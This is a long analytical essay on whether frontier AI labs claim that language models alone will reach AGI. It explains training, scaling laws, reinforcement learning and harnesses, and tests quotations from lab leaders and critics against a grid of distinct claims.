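# Do frontier AI labs say that language models alone are the only route to AGI?

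## How language models are trained, and what labs mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, aim to build AGI or something close to it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs' main products grew out of large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of text by training on an enormous amount of text. Critics and reporters often say these companies believe that language models alone will produce AGI, and that nothing else will. That claim is ambiguous because "language model" can mean different things at different stages of development, and the labs do not agree on what AGI is.

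### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rare one, a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, software feeds the model a real passage, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and nudges the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that this probability goes up a little. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. What training pushes down is the loss, the model's average surprise per token:

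L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the passage, the sum runs over all of them, and log is the natural logarithm. A token the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one it rated nearly impossible adds a lot. Perplexity is exp(L), the same quantity on another scale.

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, which add up to about 2.30. Dividing by three gives a loss of about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. Loosely, the model was as unsure at each step as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would mean a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI publishes its figures as log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss L.

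Lower perplexity is better, but it does not guarantee more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) warns against choosing between models on perplexity alone, because it mixes a model's confidence with its correctness. In an invented example, two models have to reproduce a ten-digit number. The first gives a probability of 0.99 to nine of the correct digits, but only 0.3 to the tenth, where it gives 0.7 to a wrong digit. The second gives 0.6 to every correct digit. If each model writes the digit it rates most probable, the second gets the whole number right and the first gets one digit wrong. But the first has the lower perplexity, about 1.14 compared with about 1.67.

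Comparisons of perplexity between companies are even less reliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that scores vary with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A perplexity of 2 at one lab may therefore not be equivalent to a perplexity of 2 at another.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, several of whom went on to found Anthropic, reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the dataset and the computing power grow. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, a talk from inside OpenAI, showed the curve holding across seven orders of magnitude of computing power, and boiled it down to the advice that more compute should buy a better language model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version that separates the two things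 a lab can enlarge:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five values from many smaller training runs, then use the curve to predict the result of a large one. The term with N is the penalty for too small a model, and the term with D is the penalty for too little data. If α were 0.3, making the model ten times larger would halve the first penalty but leave the second unchanged. This is why labs try to increase both together, and why each further gain takes more computing power. E remains however large N and D become, because language is not fully predictable, since a writer often has several sensible words to choose from.

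The formula predicts loss and has no term for AGI, usefulness or any particular skill. Even a lab that trusted it completely would need a separate argument that a low enough loss amounts to general intelligence.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes such an argument in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He says new abilities have kept appearing as the loss fell, so more should appear as it falls further. But he grants that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss, and that the loss's floor, E in the formula, is unknown. He is extrapolating from past results, which can be persuasive, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the scaling law.

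The meaning of "scaling laws" has also broadened. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for the observation that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. That may well be true, but it is a much broader claim than the 2020 and 2022 curves support, and "training tasks" can cover methods other than next-token prediction.

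### From base model to product

Pachocki says that, in a simplified view, developers make a current model in one large step followed by a variety of smaller ones. The large step is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token on a very large dataset. This produces a base model, which continues whatever it receives. Given a question, it may answer it or add five more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet. Developers can also turn images and sound into tokens and train on them in much the same way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (April 2026), that image generation in ChatGPT uses the same GPT architecture as text, with different data, and that speech belongs to the same family.

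Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, for instance a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming bug with a test that either passes or fails, and the training software adjusts it towards whatever scored well. There is no human text here to supply the correct next token; the signal is the score. A good deal of this training teaches models to write out their working before they answer, and people call the results reasoning models. Brockman described RL as the stage where the model practises applying what it has learned, and he put a last round after it for behaviour and usability, which he called post-training. (Many writers use "post-training" for everything after the base model, RL included.)

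People still disagree about how much RL contributes. Pachocki calls the later stages "elicitation", meaning that the abilities are already latent in the base model and RL or a good prompt draws them out. Mowshowitz objects that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture". Pachocki gives this objection some support when he lists perplexity's weaknesses, noting that step-by-step reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering perplexity at all. A company that runs huge RL programmes can still regard next-token prediction as the only source of the intelligence if Pachocki is right about elicitation, but not if RL adds abilities that the base model lacked.

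Finally, the harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, context and the chance to act repeatedly. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the model was no longer the whole story, then said, "It's about the harness." The harness can have a large effect on performance, as a September 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3 shows. This benchmark tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that kept the reasoning from one move to the next.

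People call the product of each of these stages a language model, whether it is the base model, the reasoning model trained from it with RL, or, in ordinary speech, the assistant with a browser, a code editor and a file of notes about its user. People who disagree about whether language models will reach AGI may therefore have different systems in mind.

The same confusion affects the argument over whether these systems are "just next-token predictors". The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* recounts one exchange. The journalist Kelsey Piper had argued that the label no longer fits because of fine-tuning and RL from human feedback, and commenters replied that these were extra layers on a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. Each side is partly right. A reasoning model still produces its output one token at a time, so the label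 describes its mechanism but not all of its training, a growing part of which rewards success at a task rather than resemblance to existing text.

### World models and continual learning

Researchers who doubt that this recipe is enough most often propose one of two additions. One is a world model, which predicts how an environment changes, such as how a table will look after a push, and often learns from video and records of actions. A robot's control software can use the model to test an action before the robot takes it. Supporters of world models argue that text records little of physical life. The usual reply is that predicting text well already requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, makes this argument in an interview with George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

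You can't tell which approach a company is using just from the fact that its products generate images. According to Brockman, OpenAI's video generator Sora belongs to a separate branch of technology from the GPT models, and research on that branch continues for robotics, while ChatGPT's images come from the GPT branch.

Continual learning is learning that continues after a model is released. Most models' parameters stop changing at release. A model can pick up a new word or procedure from a conversation, but loses it once that text is gone. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) observe that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and argue that robust behaviour requires them to acquire new skills and keep them. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 against the abilities of a well-educated adult and found that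 long-term memory storage was a particularly severe weakness in that generation of models.

A harness can provide a substitute by saving notes and feeding them back to the model later. Whether that counts as learning depends on who is judging. Burnell and colleagues would test how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of how it does so.

### Competing definitions of AGI

The term "AGI" goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to a paper he co-wrote with Burnell and colleagues. Its meaning has since changed so much that, as Musser writes, AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions and still lacks essential faculties by others. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds no generally accepted test for AGI, and notes that Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" that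 September did not define the term.

OpenAI's formal definition of AGI, in the charter it adopted in 2018, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires both breadth and autonomy, but "most" is vague. It could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and how much physical labour a system has to master depends on which is meant. OpenAI has also used other wordings. The one in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", doesn't mention work.

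For a time, OpenAI also had a financial threshold for AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, reportedly tied AGI to a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits, according to a January 2025 report in Time. The two companies rewrote the deal in April 2026 so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments no longer depend on technological progress, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). OpenAI's new statement of principles, from the same month, puts less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

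Brockman's working definition of AGI is narrower than the charter's. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes the end of the Kantrowitz interview, where he predicted AGI within a couple of years. He expected it to be "jagged", meaning uneven across tasks, but able to do almost any "intellectual task of how you use your computer".

The Google DeepMind framework sets a higher standard. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose comparing a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scored above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each. In their view, falling behind people on even one faculty would show that the system lacks the generality of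 human intelligence. The taxonomy also includes control of a body or a robot, under the faculty of generating outputs.

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" and sets a far higher standard. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. It can do what a person working remotely can do, so it needs no body, although it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This definition requires more skill than DeepMind's median adult has, but less physical presence than some readings of OpenAI's charter require, so the definitions cannot be ranked simply from easy to hard.

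When one definition of AGI includes all the requirements of another and adds more, a method that meets the broader definition also meets the narrower one, but a method that meets the narrower one may not meet the broader. If AGI means doing nearly any intellectual task on a computer, the claim that language models are enough for AGI doesn't require a robot, and a good set of saved notes might substitute for lasting learning. If AGI means having all ten of DeepMind's faculties at a human level, the claim also requires evidence on learning, attention and social cognition, and one clear failure would refute it. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model can do and still reach opposite conclusions about the claim.

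A modest definition of AGI makes it harder for a lab to maintain that language models are the only route, because more methods are likely to reach an easier target.

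## Stating the claim so that a quotation can be tested against it

The charge that labs see language models as the only route to AGI joins two claims, and people often support it with quotations that make neither. Five claims tend to run together:

- Sufficiency: language models are enough for AGI.
- Exclusivity: no other method can reach AGI.
- Necessity: any AGI will have a language model as one of its parts.
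- Chosen bet: the lab has decided to put its money, computing power and staff mainly into language models.
- Research automation: language models will do the AI research that finds whatever is still missing.

The charge needs both sufficiency and exclusivity, and neither brings the other with it. Language models could be enough for AGI while some quite different method was also enough. Exclusivity could be true, in an empty sense, if nothing at all could reach AGI. (A language model with superfluous parts bolted on doesn't count as another method. One that fails without the extra part does.)

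The other three claims are weaker than they sound. Suppose the only way to reach AGI is to combine a language model with a separate world model. Language models are then necessary but not sufficient, and a method other than language models alone does reach AGI. Necessity and sufficiency are easy to confuse in English because "only with language models" expresses necessity, while "with language models only" comes close to expressing sufficiency.

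As an example of the chosen bet, suppose a lab can afford only one large programme, and its leaders give language models a 30% chance of reaching AGI and four other approaches 10% each. Choosing language models would be sensible, even though the leaders expect them to fall short and think any of the other four approaches might work. Real labs also have customers for their language models, which gives them a reason to build more whatever they believe about AGI.

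Suppose that agents built on language models, which are not AGI themselves, run thousands of experiments and discover a new kind of system that is AGI but not a language model. An executive might still say that language models "got us to AGI", meaning that they led to it. To keep the claims apart, a claim of sufficiency has to be about the system that meets the definition of AGI, and the tools that researchers used to find it belong under research automation.

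Research automation itself is also open to doubt, because a model may lack the abilities it would need to discover what it lacks. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, raised this in a conversation that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Patel had asked why superintelligence might still not have arrived by 2036. According to a Chinese summary of the talk, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill suggested that progress might eventually require entirely new techniques that existing AI could not help invent.

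### Four readings of "language model"

The meaning of each claim depends on what the speaker counts as a language model. Based on the stages of development, the term has four possible meanings: a base model that predicts text, a base model that also predicts images and sound, a model after RL, and a trained model in a harness. With five claims, that makes twenty combinations.

| Claim | Text-only base model | Multimodal base model | Model after RL | Model in a harness |
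|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Predicting text is enough | Predicting text, images and sound is enough | Pretraining plus RL is enough | A trained model with tools and memory is enough |
| Exclusivity | Nothing but text prediction can work | Nothing but prediction across these media can work | Nothing but pretraining plus RL can work | Nothing but a trained model with tools and memory can work |
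| Necessity | AGI will contain a text predictor | AGI will contain a multimodal predictor | AGI will contain an RL-trained language model | AGI will contain a language model with tools and memory |
| Chosen bet | Most effort goes into text pretraining | Most effort goes into multimodal pretraining | Most effort goes into pretraining and RL | Most effort goes into models and the software around them |
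| Research automation | A text predictor will find the rest | A multimodal predictor will find the rest | An RL-trained model will find the rest | Agents built on language models will find the rest |

The claims in the sufficiency row get weaker from left to right. Anyone who thinks a text-only base model is enough must think the same of a model with RL and tools, since a developer could leave the additions unused. The claims in the exclusivity row also weaken from left to right, because someone who rules out everything except text prediction has also ruled out RL. The necessity row runs in roughly the opposite direction, because if AGI needs a language model in a harness, it needs a language model.

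When critics accuse a lab of bare next-token scaling, they mean that it seeks AGI only by enlarging pretraining. That accusation concerns the two left-hand columns, so evidence from the right-hand columns doesn't support it. If an executive makes the bold claim that a reasoning model with a browser and a code editor will become AGI, that doesn't show that the lab is relying only on larger pretraining.

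The column for a quotation depends first on the speaker's noun. "Text models", "our current systems" and "agents" belong in different columns, and the products on sale at the time help show what "current systems" meant. If the noun is still ambiguous, a claim of sufficiency or exclusivity belongs in the rightmost column that fits, because that is the weakest claim the speaker could have meant. A necessity claim with an ambiguous noun supports only the weakest reading, that AGI will need some kind of language model.

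The next step is to use the verb to find the row and record how strongly the speaker held the claim, as asserted, thought likely, thought possible, doubted or denied. One quotation can fill several cells, and a cell stays blank if the speaker didn't address it. An executive who never mentions other methods hasn't said that they would fail, and most mistakes in the exclusivity row come from readers filling in that blank themselves.

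### Weighing a statement

A quotation in the correct cell may still be poor evidence of what a lab believes. The speaker's position matters most. A chief executive or a company document can commit the company, a staff researcher usually can't, and a former employee knows the lab as it was when they left. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, gave an interview that the investment firm Sequoia Capital titled *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. The title is very nearly the sufficiency claim for a model after RL, since the interview treats pretraining, post-training and reasoning as the main ingredients. The interview is good evidence that someone senior at OpenAI came to this view, but much weaker evidence of the company's position after he left.

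Speakers also have financial interests. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies have made big investments which "have to pay off" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*). This is a reason to discount an executive's optimism about the product, and equally a reason to discount the claims of a critic who is raising money for a rival method.

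Claims that a method "will" reach AGI need to be recorded separately from claims that it "could". Someone who says "could" may put the chance at 5% or 60%, so a careful reader records only "thought possible" unless the speaker says more. Reporters tend to drop "could" first when they shorten a statement.

Views also change, so a quotation from one month may not reflect the speaker's opinion in another. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was saying four years or even sooner, and he linked the new forecast to growing confidence in the industry's technical approach, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

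The reverse problem occurs when an old remark is republished under a new date. In October 2026, TechRadar ran Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, which features a remark Chollet made on a podcast in 2024. The article adds that no language model has come close to the mark on Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark, although OpenAI had achieved a near-perfect, adapter-assisted score on ARC-AGI-3 a month earlier.

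The wording of an answer can also vary within one published interview. In Kantrowitz's interview with Brockman, the quotation near the top about text models going to AGI is a compressed version of the answer printed further down. The longer version includes Brockman's question about whether a text model can have a real conception of how the world works. Even that transcript is "edited lightly for length and clarity", so any reading that depends on a single word should be checked against the recording.

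What a quotation shows also depends on how the speaker defines AGI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived. His example, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, was an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Under that definition, it is easy to claim that language models are sufficient for AGI.

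### Hassabis on "the entirety of the AGI system"

Hassabis spoke to Axios co-founder Mike Allen at a summit in San Francisco on 4 December 2025. Two reports of the interview include different parts of his answer. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI scaling 'must be pushed to the maximum'* reports that he argued for scaling current systems as far as possible because, at the minimum, this "will be a key component of the final AGI system". He added, "It could be the entirety of the AGI system."

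Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) omits that second sentence but includes Hassabis's best guess from the same answer, that AGI would take one or two more big breakthroughs "in addition to scaling". He meant breakthroughs on the level of the Transformer, the network design underneath today's language models, or AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that learned to beat the best human Go players.

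A Business Insider reporter also paraphrased Hassabis, writing that scaling alone "will likely get the industry to AGI", but that he suspected one or two other breakthroughs would be needed as well. The sentence contradicts itself, because scaling alone can't be enough if other breakthroughs are needed. A reader who remembers only the first half would think Hassabis expected scaling alone to lead to AGI, when he thought it was possible but on balance doubted it.

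| Claim | Hassabis's words | "Scaling alone will likely" suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Thought possible, but doubted on balance | Thought likely |
| Exclusivity | Blank | Blank |
| Necessity | Asserted | Blank |
| Chosen bet | Asserted | Blank |
| Research automation | Blank | Blank |

Hassabis spoke of "current systems", which Axios explained as large language models like Gemini. Gemini 3, which had just come out, was a multimodal model trained with RL, so the remark fairly clearly belongs in the "model after RL" column or one further right. It isn't fair evidence that Google DeepMind thinks text prediction is enough.

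The necessity mark is slightly generous, because Hassabis predicted what the final AGI system would contain, which is a slightly weaker claim than saying that no AGI could exist without it. His words count against scaling existing techniques alone, but his guess about breakthroughs leaves open whether people would call the result a language model. A breakthrough on the level of the Transformer might produce a much better language model, or something that nobody would call one.

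His definition of AGI was demanding. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of the same interview, he required all human cognitive abilities, including invention and creativity, and named continual learning and long-term planning among the missing pieces. By that standard, even "could be the entirety" is a substantial statement from a lab's chief executive. A critic can fairly quote it if the quotation keeps "could" and the best guess appears alongside it.

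### Forecasts about timing

Seven weeks later, Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026), a Fortune report from the World Economic Forum, described two opposing camps. It placed Hassabis and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, in one camp, as experts who say that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in the other.

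The evidence for the second camp is about timing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the audience that AI would do all the work of software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the world was already starting to slip past human-level AGI. As Kahn reports the remarks, neither man named a method, so neither remark can be entered in the sufficiency or exclusivity rows. Ten months earlier, Barfield's article similarly set LeCun's comments on the limits of scaling against Altman's and Amodei's on how soon AGI might come.

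The inference has some merit, because a person who expects AGI in two years probably doesn't think it depends on an invention that nobody has started on. But some people expect AGI soon and still think today's methods aren't enough. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models and then left the company, once thought that scaling up RL would lead straight to AGI. He now thinks that continual learning and multimodal perception are also needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, but he still expects AGI by 2029. A lab that doubts today's methods might also forecast AGI soon because it expects its models to speed up the search for new ones.

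The disagreement over dates may come partly from definitions. At Davos, Hassabis again said that AGI must have every human cognitive capability, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Amodei was forecasting performance at software and research, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other.

The first camp is also divided, because LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether language models are necessary for AGI. LeCun said that language models would never get there and that a completely different approach was needed. He was denying that they are sufficient and, on the natural reading, that they are necessary. Hassabis said that AGI wouldn't come from models built exactly like today's and that "maybe" one or two more breakthroughs were needed. In remarks quoted by CMSWire, he explicitly rejected LeCun's view that large foundation models are a dead end.

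### John Schulman on chat models

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and led the work on RL from human feedback that produced ChatGPT. This method trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In September 2026 an unsigned daily.dev post, *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, summarised a thread of his, and the site updated the post in October. According to the post, conversational ability and general intelligence are different things, and improving the first doesn't automatically produce the second.

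The post does not quote Schulman directly, so any coding of it is provisional. Taken at face value, it says that one kind of model trained with RL, the kind tuned for conversation, is not sufficient for AGI. RL on mathematics, programming and long tasks is a different form of training, and the post presents agents and reasoning models as the more promising direction. Replacing "chat models" with "language models" in a headline would move the remark across most of the grid.

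The post also counts Schulman's doubts as a case of OpenAI's "own researchers" questioning the approach, but when he expressed them he was chief scientist at another company, Thinking Machines, as Patel's introduction makes clear. His remark can't show what OpenAI believes now or that it ever regarded chat training as enough.

His own words in that conversation with Patel, published four days before the daily.dev post, give a better idea of his position. He said that people greet each new model as AGI, then after a month or so of use it starts to feel dumb, and that this cycle might just keep going. He also thought that weak judgment and poor self-checking still limit how much a model speeds up research. Yet 张 reports that he expects AI to surpass top human experts at all the cognitive work one can do on a computer, perhaps within three or four years. None of this suggests that he has given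 up on the wider family of methods.

### The AAAI survey

The figure that writers cite most often against the labs comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, made of its community. The AGI chapter of its report *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) states that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The chapter presents this as a sign of doubt about "current machine learning paradigms", in the plural. The statement that respondents judged doesn't contain the phrase "language models".

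It does appear in The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Barfield quotes the survey's wording almost exactly, but uses it to support LeCun's remark that "just scaling up LLMs" won't produce human-level AI.

Both articles are right to extend the answer to language models, since if every current approach will fall short when scaled up, language models will too. But they leave out "scaling up". A respondent could truthfully answer "very unlikely" and still expect language models to reach AGI once somebody adds a new way for them to learn after release. The change of wording also implies that respondents judged language models in particular and preferred some other existing method. They may have, but the 61.8% who estimated in the chapter on reasoning that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic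 (methods that work with explicit rules and logic) were answering a different question.

The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and corporate research for 19%. By region, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on embodied AI, where AAAI warns of self-selection bias. If the share who answered the AGI questions was within that range, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

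The respondents gave those opinions before the report came out in March 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. A mostly academic sample is also a poor guide to what people inside the labs think. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University told AFP that researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work for the companies. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers outside the labs doubted that scaling would be enough, but it is not evidence about whether the labs claim that it would be.

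### What critics attribute to the labs

The best-known critics are often more careful than the headlines on articles that quote them. Chollet said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. As Afifi-Sabet presents it, his complaint is that money has gone into language models at the expense of other approaches. On this account, the industry chose to bet on language models, and OpenAI started it. Chollet himself denies that language models are sufficient for AGI, since he regards them as a dead end. But his complaint would hold even if everyone at OpenAI privately agreed with him, because a bet can take money away from the alternatives whatever its backers believe. It is also unclear which meaning of "language model" applies here. In 2024 the term would mostly have meant base models with some tuning for chat, but readers in October 2026 probably didn't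 take it that way.

Kahn reports that LeCun made a similar charge at Davos, where he called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" and said that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench". "Digging the same trench" describes a bet the labs have chosen to make. "LLM-pilled" also attributes a belief to them, presumably that language models are sufficient for AGI, though LeCun named no executive who had stated it. He knows one lab in detail from his time at Meta, but he also has a commercial interest in the argument because he left to found a company that develops world models. The Decoder reports much the same complaint from Tworek, who says that all the big labs are optimising the same Transformer technology. He blames competition, rigid organisation and high pay, none of which requires anybody to believe that the Transformer is enough.

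The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to saying outright that labs consider language models sufficient for AGI. He himself argues in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025) that AGI is achievable but that large language models won't get us there. In an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society, quoted by R&D World, he said that Altman talks about scaling laws "like they're a property of the universe", and that for a quarter of a century he had heard people promise to solve the problem next year with a little more data. If "a little more data" is a fair summary of what a lab thinks, that lab belongs in the sufficiency row, in one of the two base-model columns. Marcus made a weaker charge in the same speech, that society is making a trillion-dollar bet on AGI being close. This charge combines a chosen bet with a forecast, and it is about society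 at large rather than the labs specifically.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling to get to AGI*, Marcus recalls that Altman ridiculed his 2022 argument that scaling would not be enough, and quotes Altman saying, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman expected that architecture to bring as big a gain as Transformers brought over LSTMs, an older type of network for handling sequences.

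This is useful evidence, but I don't think it supports the headline.

Altman bet that a better architecture exists, but he didn't say that AGI needs one, so his remark leaves open whether language models are sufficient. If the new architecture turned out not to be a language model, the remark would count against the claim that language models are the only route. Marcus adds in brackets that Altman meant finding the breakthrough with AI's help, which would put the remark in the research automation row.

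Marcus presents the remark as a reversal of Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He reads that confident claim as being about scaling, but Altman doesn't name a method in the words Marcus quotes. Similarly, ridiculing a critic's argument is some evidence of disagreement with it, but it isn't the same as asserting the opposite.

In the remarks above, these critics mostly accuse the labs of betting too heavily on one method, and sometimes of thinking that method is enough. None of them accuses a lab of believing that every other method must fail.

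## Testing OpenAI's statements

OpenAI has come closer than most labs to saying that language models are enough to reach AGI. Greg Brockman said in April 2026 that text models are going to reach AGI. Sam Altman's position is less clear. He doubted in 2023 that language models would be enough, was confident by January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and a year later was still talking about future breakthroughs. The models also changed over those years, so the dates of the statements matter.

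### Altman at Cambridge in 2023

Altman was at Cambridge to accept a fellowship on OpenAI's behalf when students asked him whether further scaling of language models would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* quotes his answer: "I think we need another breakthrough." He wanted OpenAI to keep pushing language models and thought they could still improve a lot. He allowed that the missing abilities, which he considered critical to general intelligence, might emerge if somebody pushed the models far enough, but within reason he didn't expect it. Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way* dates the talk to 1 November 2023.

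As an example, he said that a system that can't discover new physics isn't a superintelligence, and that teaching a model to clone human behaviour and human text wouldn't get it there. He said OpenAI's next quest was to find out what it had to do "in addition to a language model". He had switched from AGI to superintelligence just before giving this test, so a system could fail it and still be AGI. But the first half of his answer is about general intelligence, and it is clear enough to count as doubt about sufficiency in the two base-model columns and as an open statement of the chosen bet. "In addition to" also suggests that he expected a language model to be part of the result, which is weak evidence for the necessity row.

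It's less clear that Altman was doubting what people now call reasoning models, because OpenAI hadn't released one yet. In a later blog post, Altman (2025) credited two colleagues with early ideas behind "the reasoning breakthrough". He doesn't say there that this was the breakthrough he had asked for at Cambridge, but it would fit, because RL goes beyond cloning human text. If RL was what he thought was missing, he could have grown more confident without changing his mind about text prediction.

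The critics took Altman's remark as a stronger claim than it was. The Decoder reports that Marcus translated it as "Deep learning is hitting a wall", while LeCun took it to mean that scaling these models gives diminishing returns. Neither reading fits very well with what Altman had just said, which was that the peak was still far away.

### The essays of 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 Altman published an essay called *The Intelligence Age*. Lockwood quotes its central claim, that deep learning worked and "got predictably better with scale". Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, covers language models but also video generators, AlphaGo and most of the world models that critics want the labs to build. Somebody who thinks deep learning will reach AGI could mean any of these, so the essay can't fill a cell in the grid.

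In *Reflections*, from January 2025, Altman wrote the sentence that people quote most, that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He names no method in the essay, but he gives two hints. He opens by saying that OpenAI has moved into "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning", and right after the quoted sentence he predicts that AI agents may join the workforce that year. If those hints show what he had in mind, he was thinking of a reasoning model in a harness. They may not, and knowing how to build something can include knowing which research remains. He also wrote that AI development had taken many twists and turns and that OpenAI expected more. The sufficiency cell should stay blank, with a note that he sounded confident about some method.

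The confidence had limits even at the time. Two weeks later, after fans took teasers from OpenAI's staff as a sign that the company had already reached its goal, Altman told them to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025). Time noted that he had recently called AGI "a very sloppy term".

*Three Observations*, published in February 2025, is the essay that sounds most like a theory of scaling. Altman's first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. As a formula:

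I ≈ k log R

I is intelligence, R is resources and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If going from $100 million to $1 billion buys one step, the next step takes $10 billion and the one after that takes $100 billion. In the long run, this is a good investment only if each step is worth at least ten times as much as the last. Altman supplies that assumption in his third observation, where he says the economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His argument is about financial returns and would work just as well if no step ever counted as AGI.

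Taken literally, the formula does imply that enough resources would produce AGI. A logarithm has no upper limit, so any level of intelligence, including whatever level counts as AGI, requires a finite amount of resources. But that amount could be more than the world can supply. A more serious problem is that the formula treats intelligence as one quantity, which assumes that extra resources produce every ability AGI needs, and the critics dispute that assumption. Altman himself expected gaps in ability. The software agent he imagined in the essay would not have the biggest new ideas, would need a lot of supervision and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things.

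Altman lists training compute, data and inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses when it runs, as the resources. The pretraining curves of 2020 and 2022 don't include inference compute, but it matters because reasoning models get better answers by working for longer. So even in this essay, Altman wasn't describing next-token scaling alone. He defined AGI modestly, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, and added that the technical road ahead looked "fairly clear". Together, these statements justify rating sufficiency as "thought likely" in the harness column.

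In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 (an early OpenAI reasoning model) "will take us very far", and that most of the path ahead was lit. He did not say they would take OpenAI all the way. He also expected existing tools to help researchers find further scientific insights, perhaps including better algorithms, and called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is one of the earliest clear entries for OpenAI in the research automation row.

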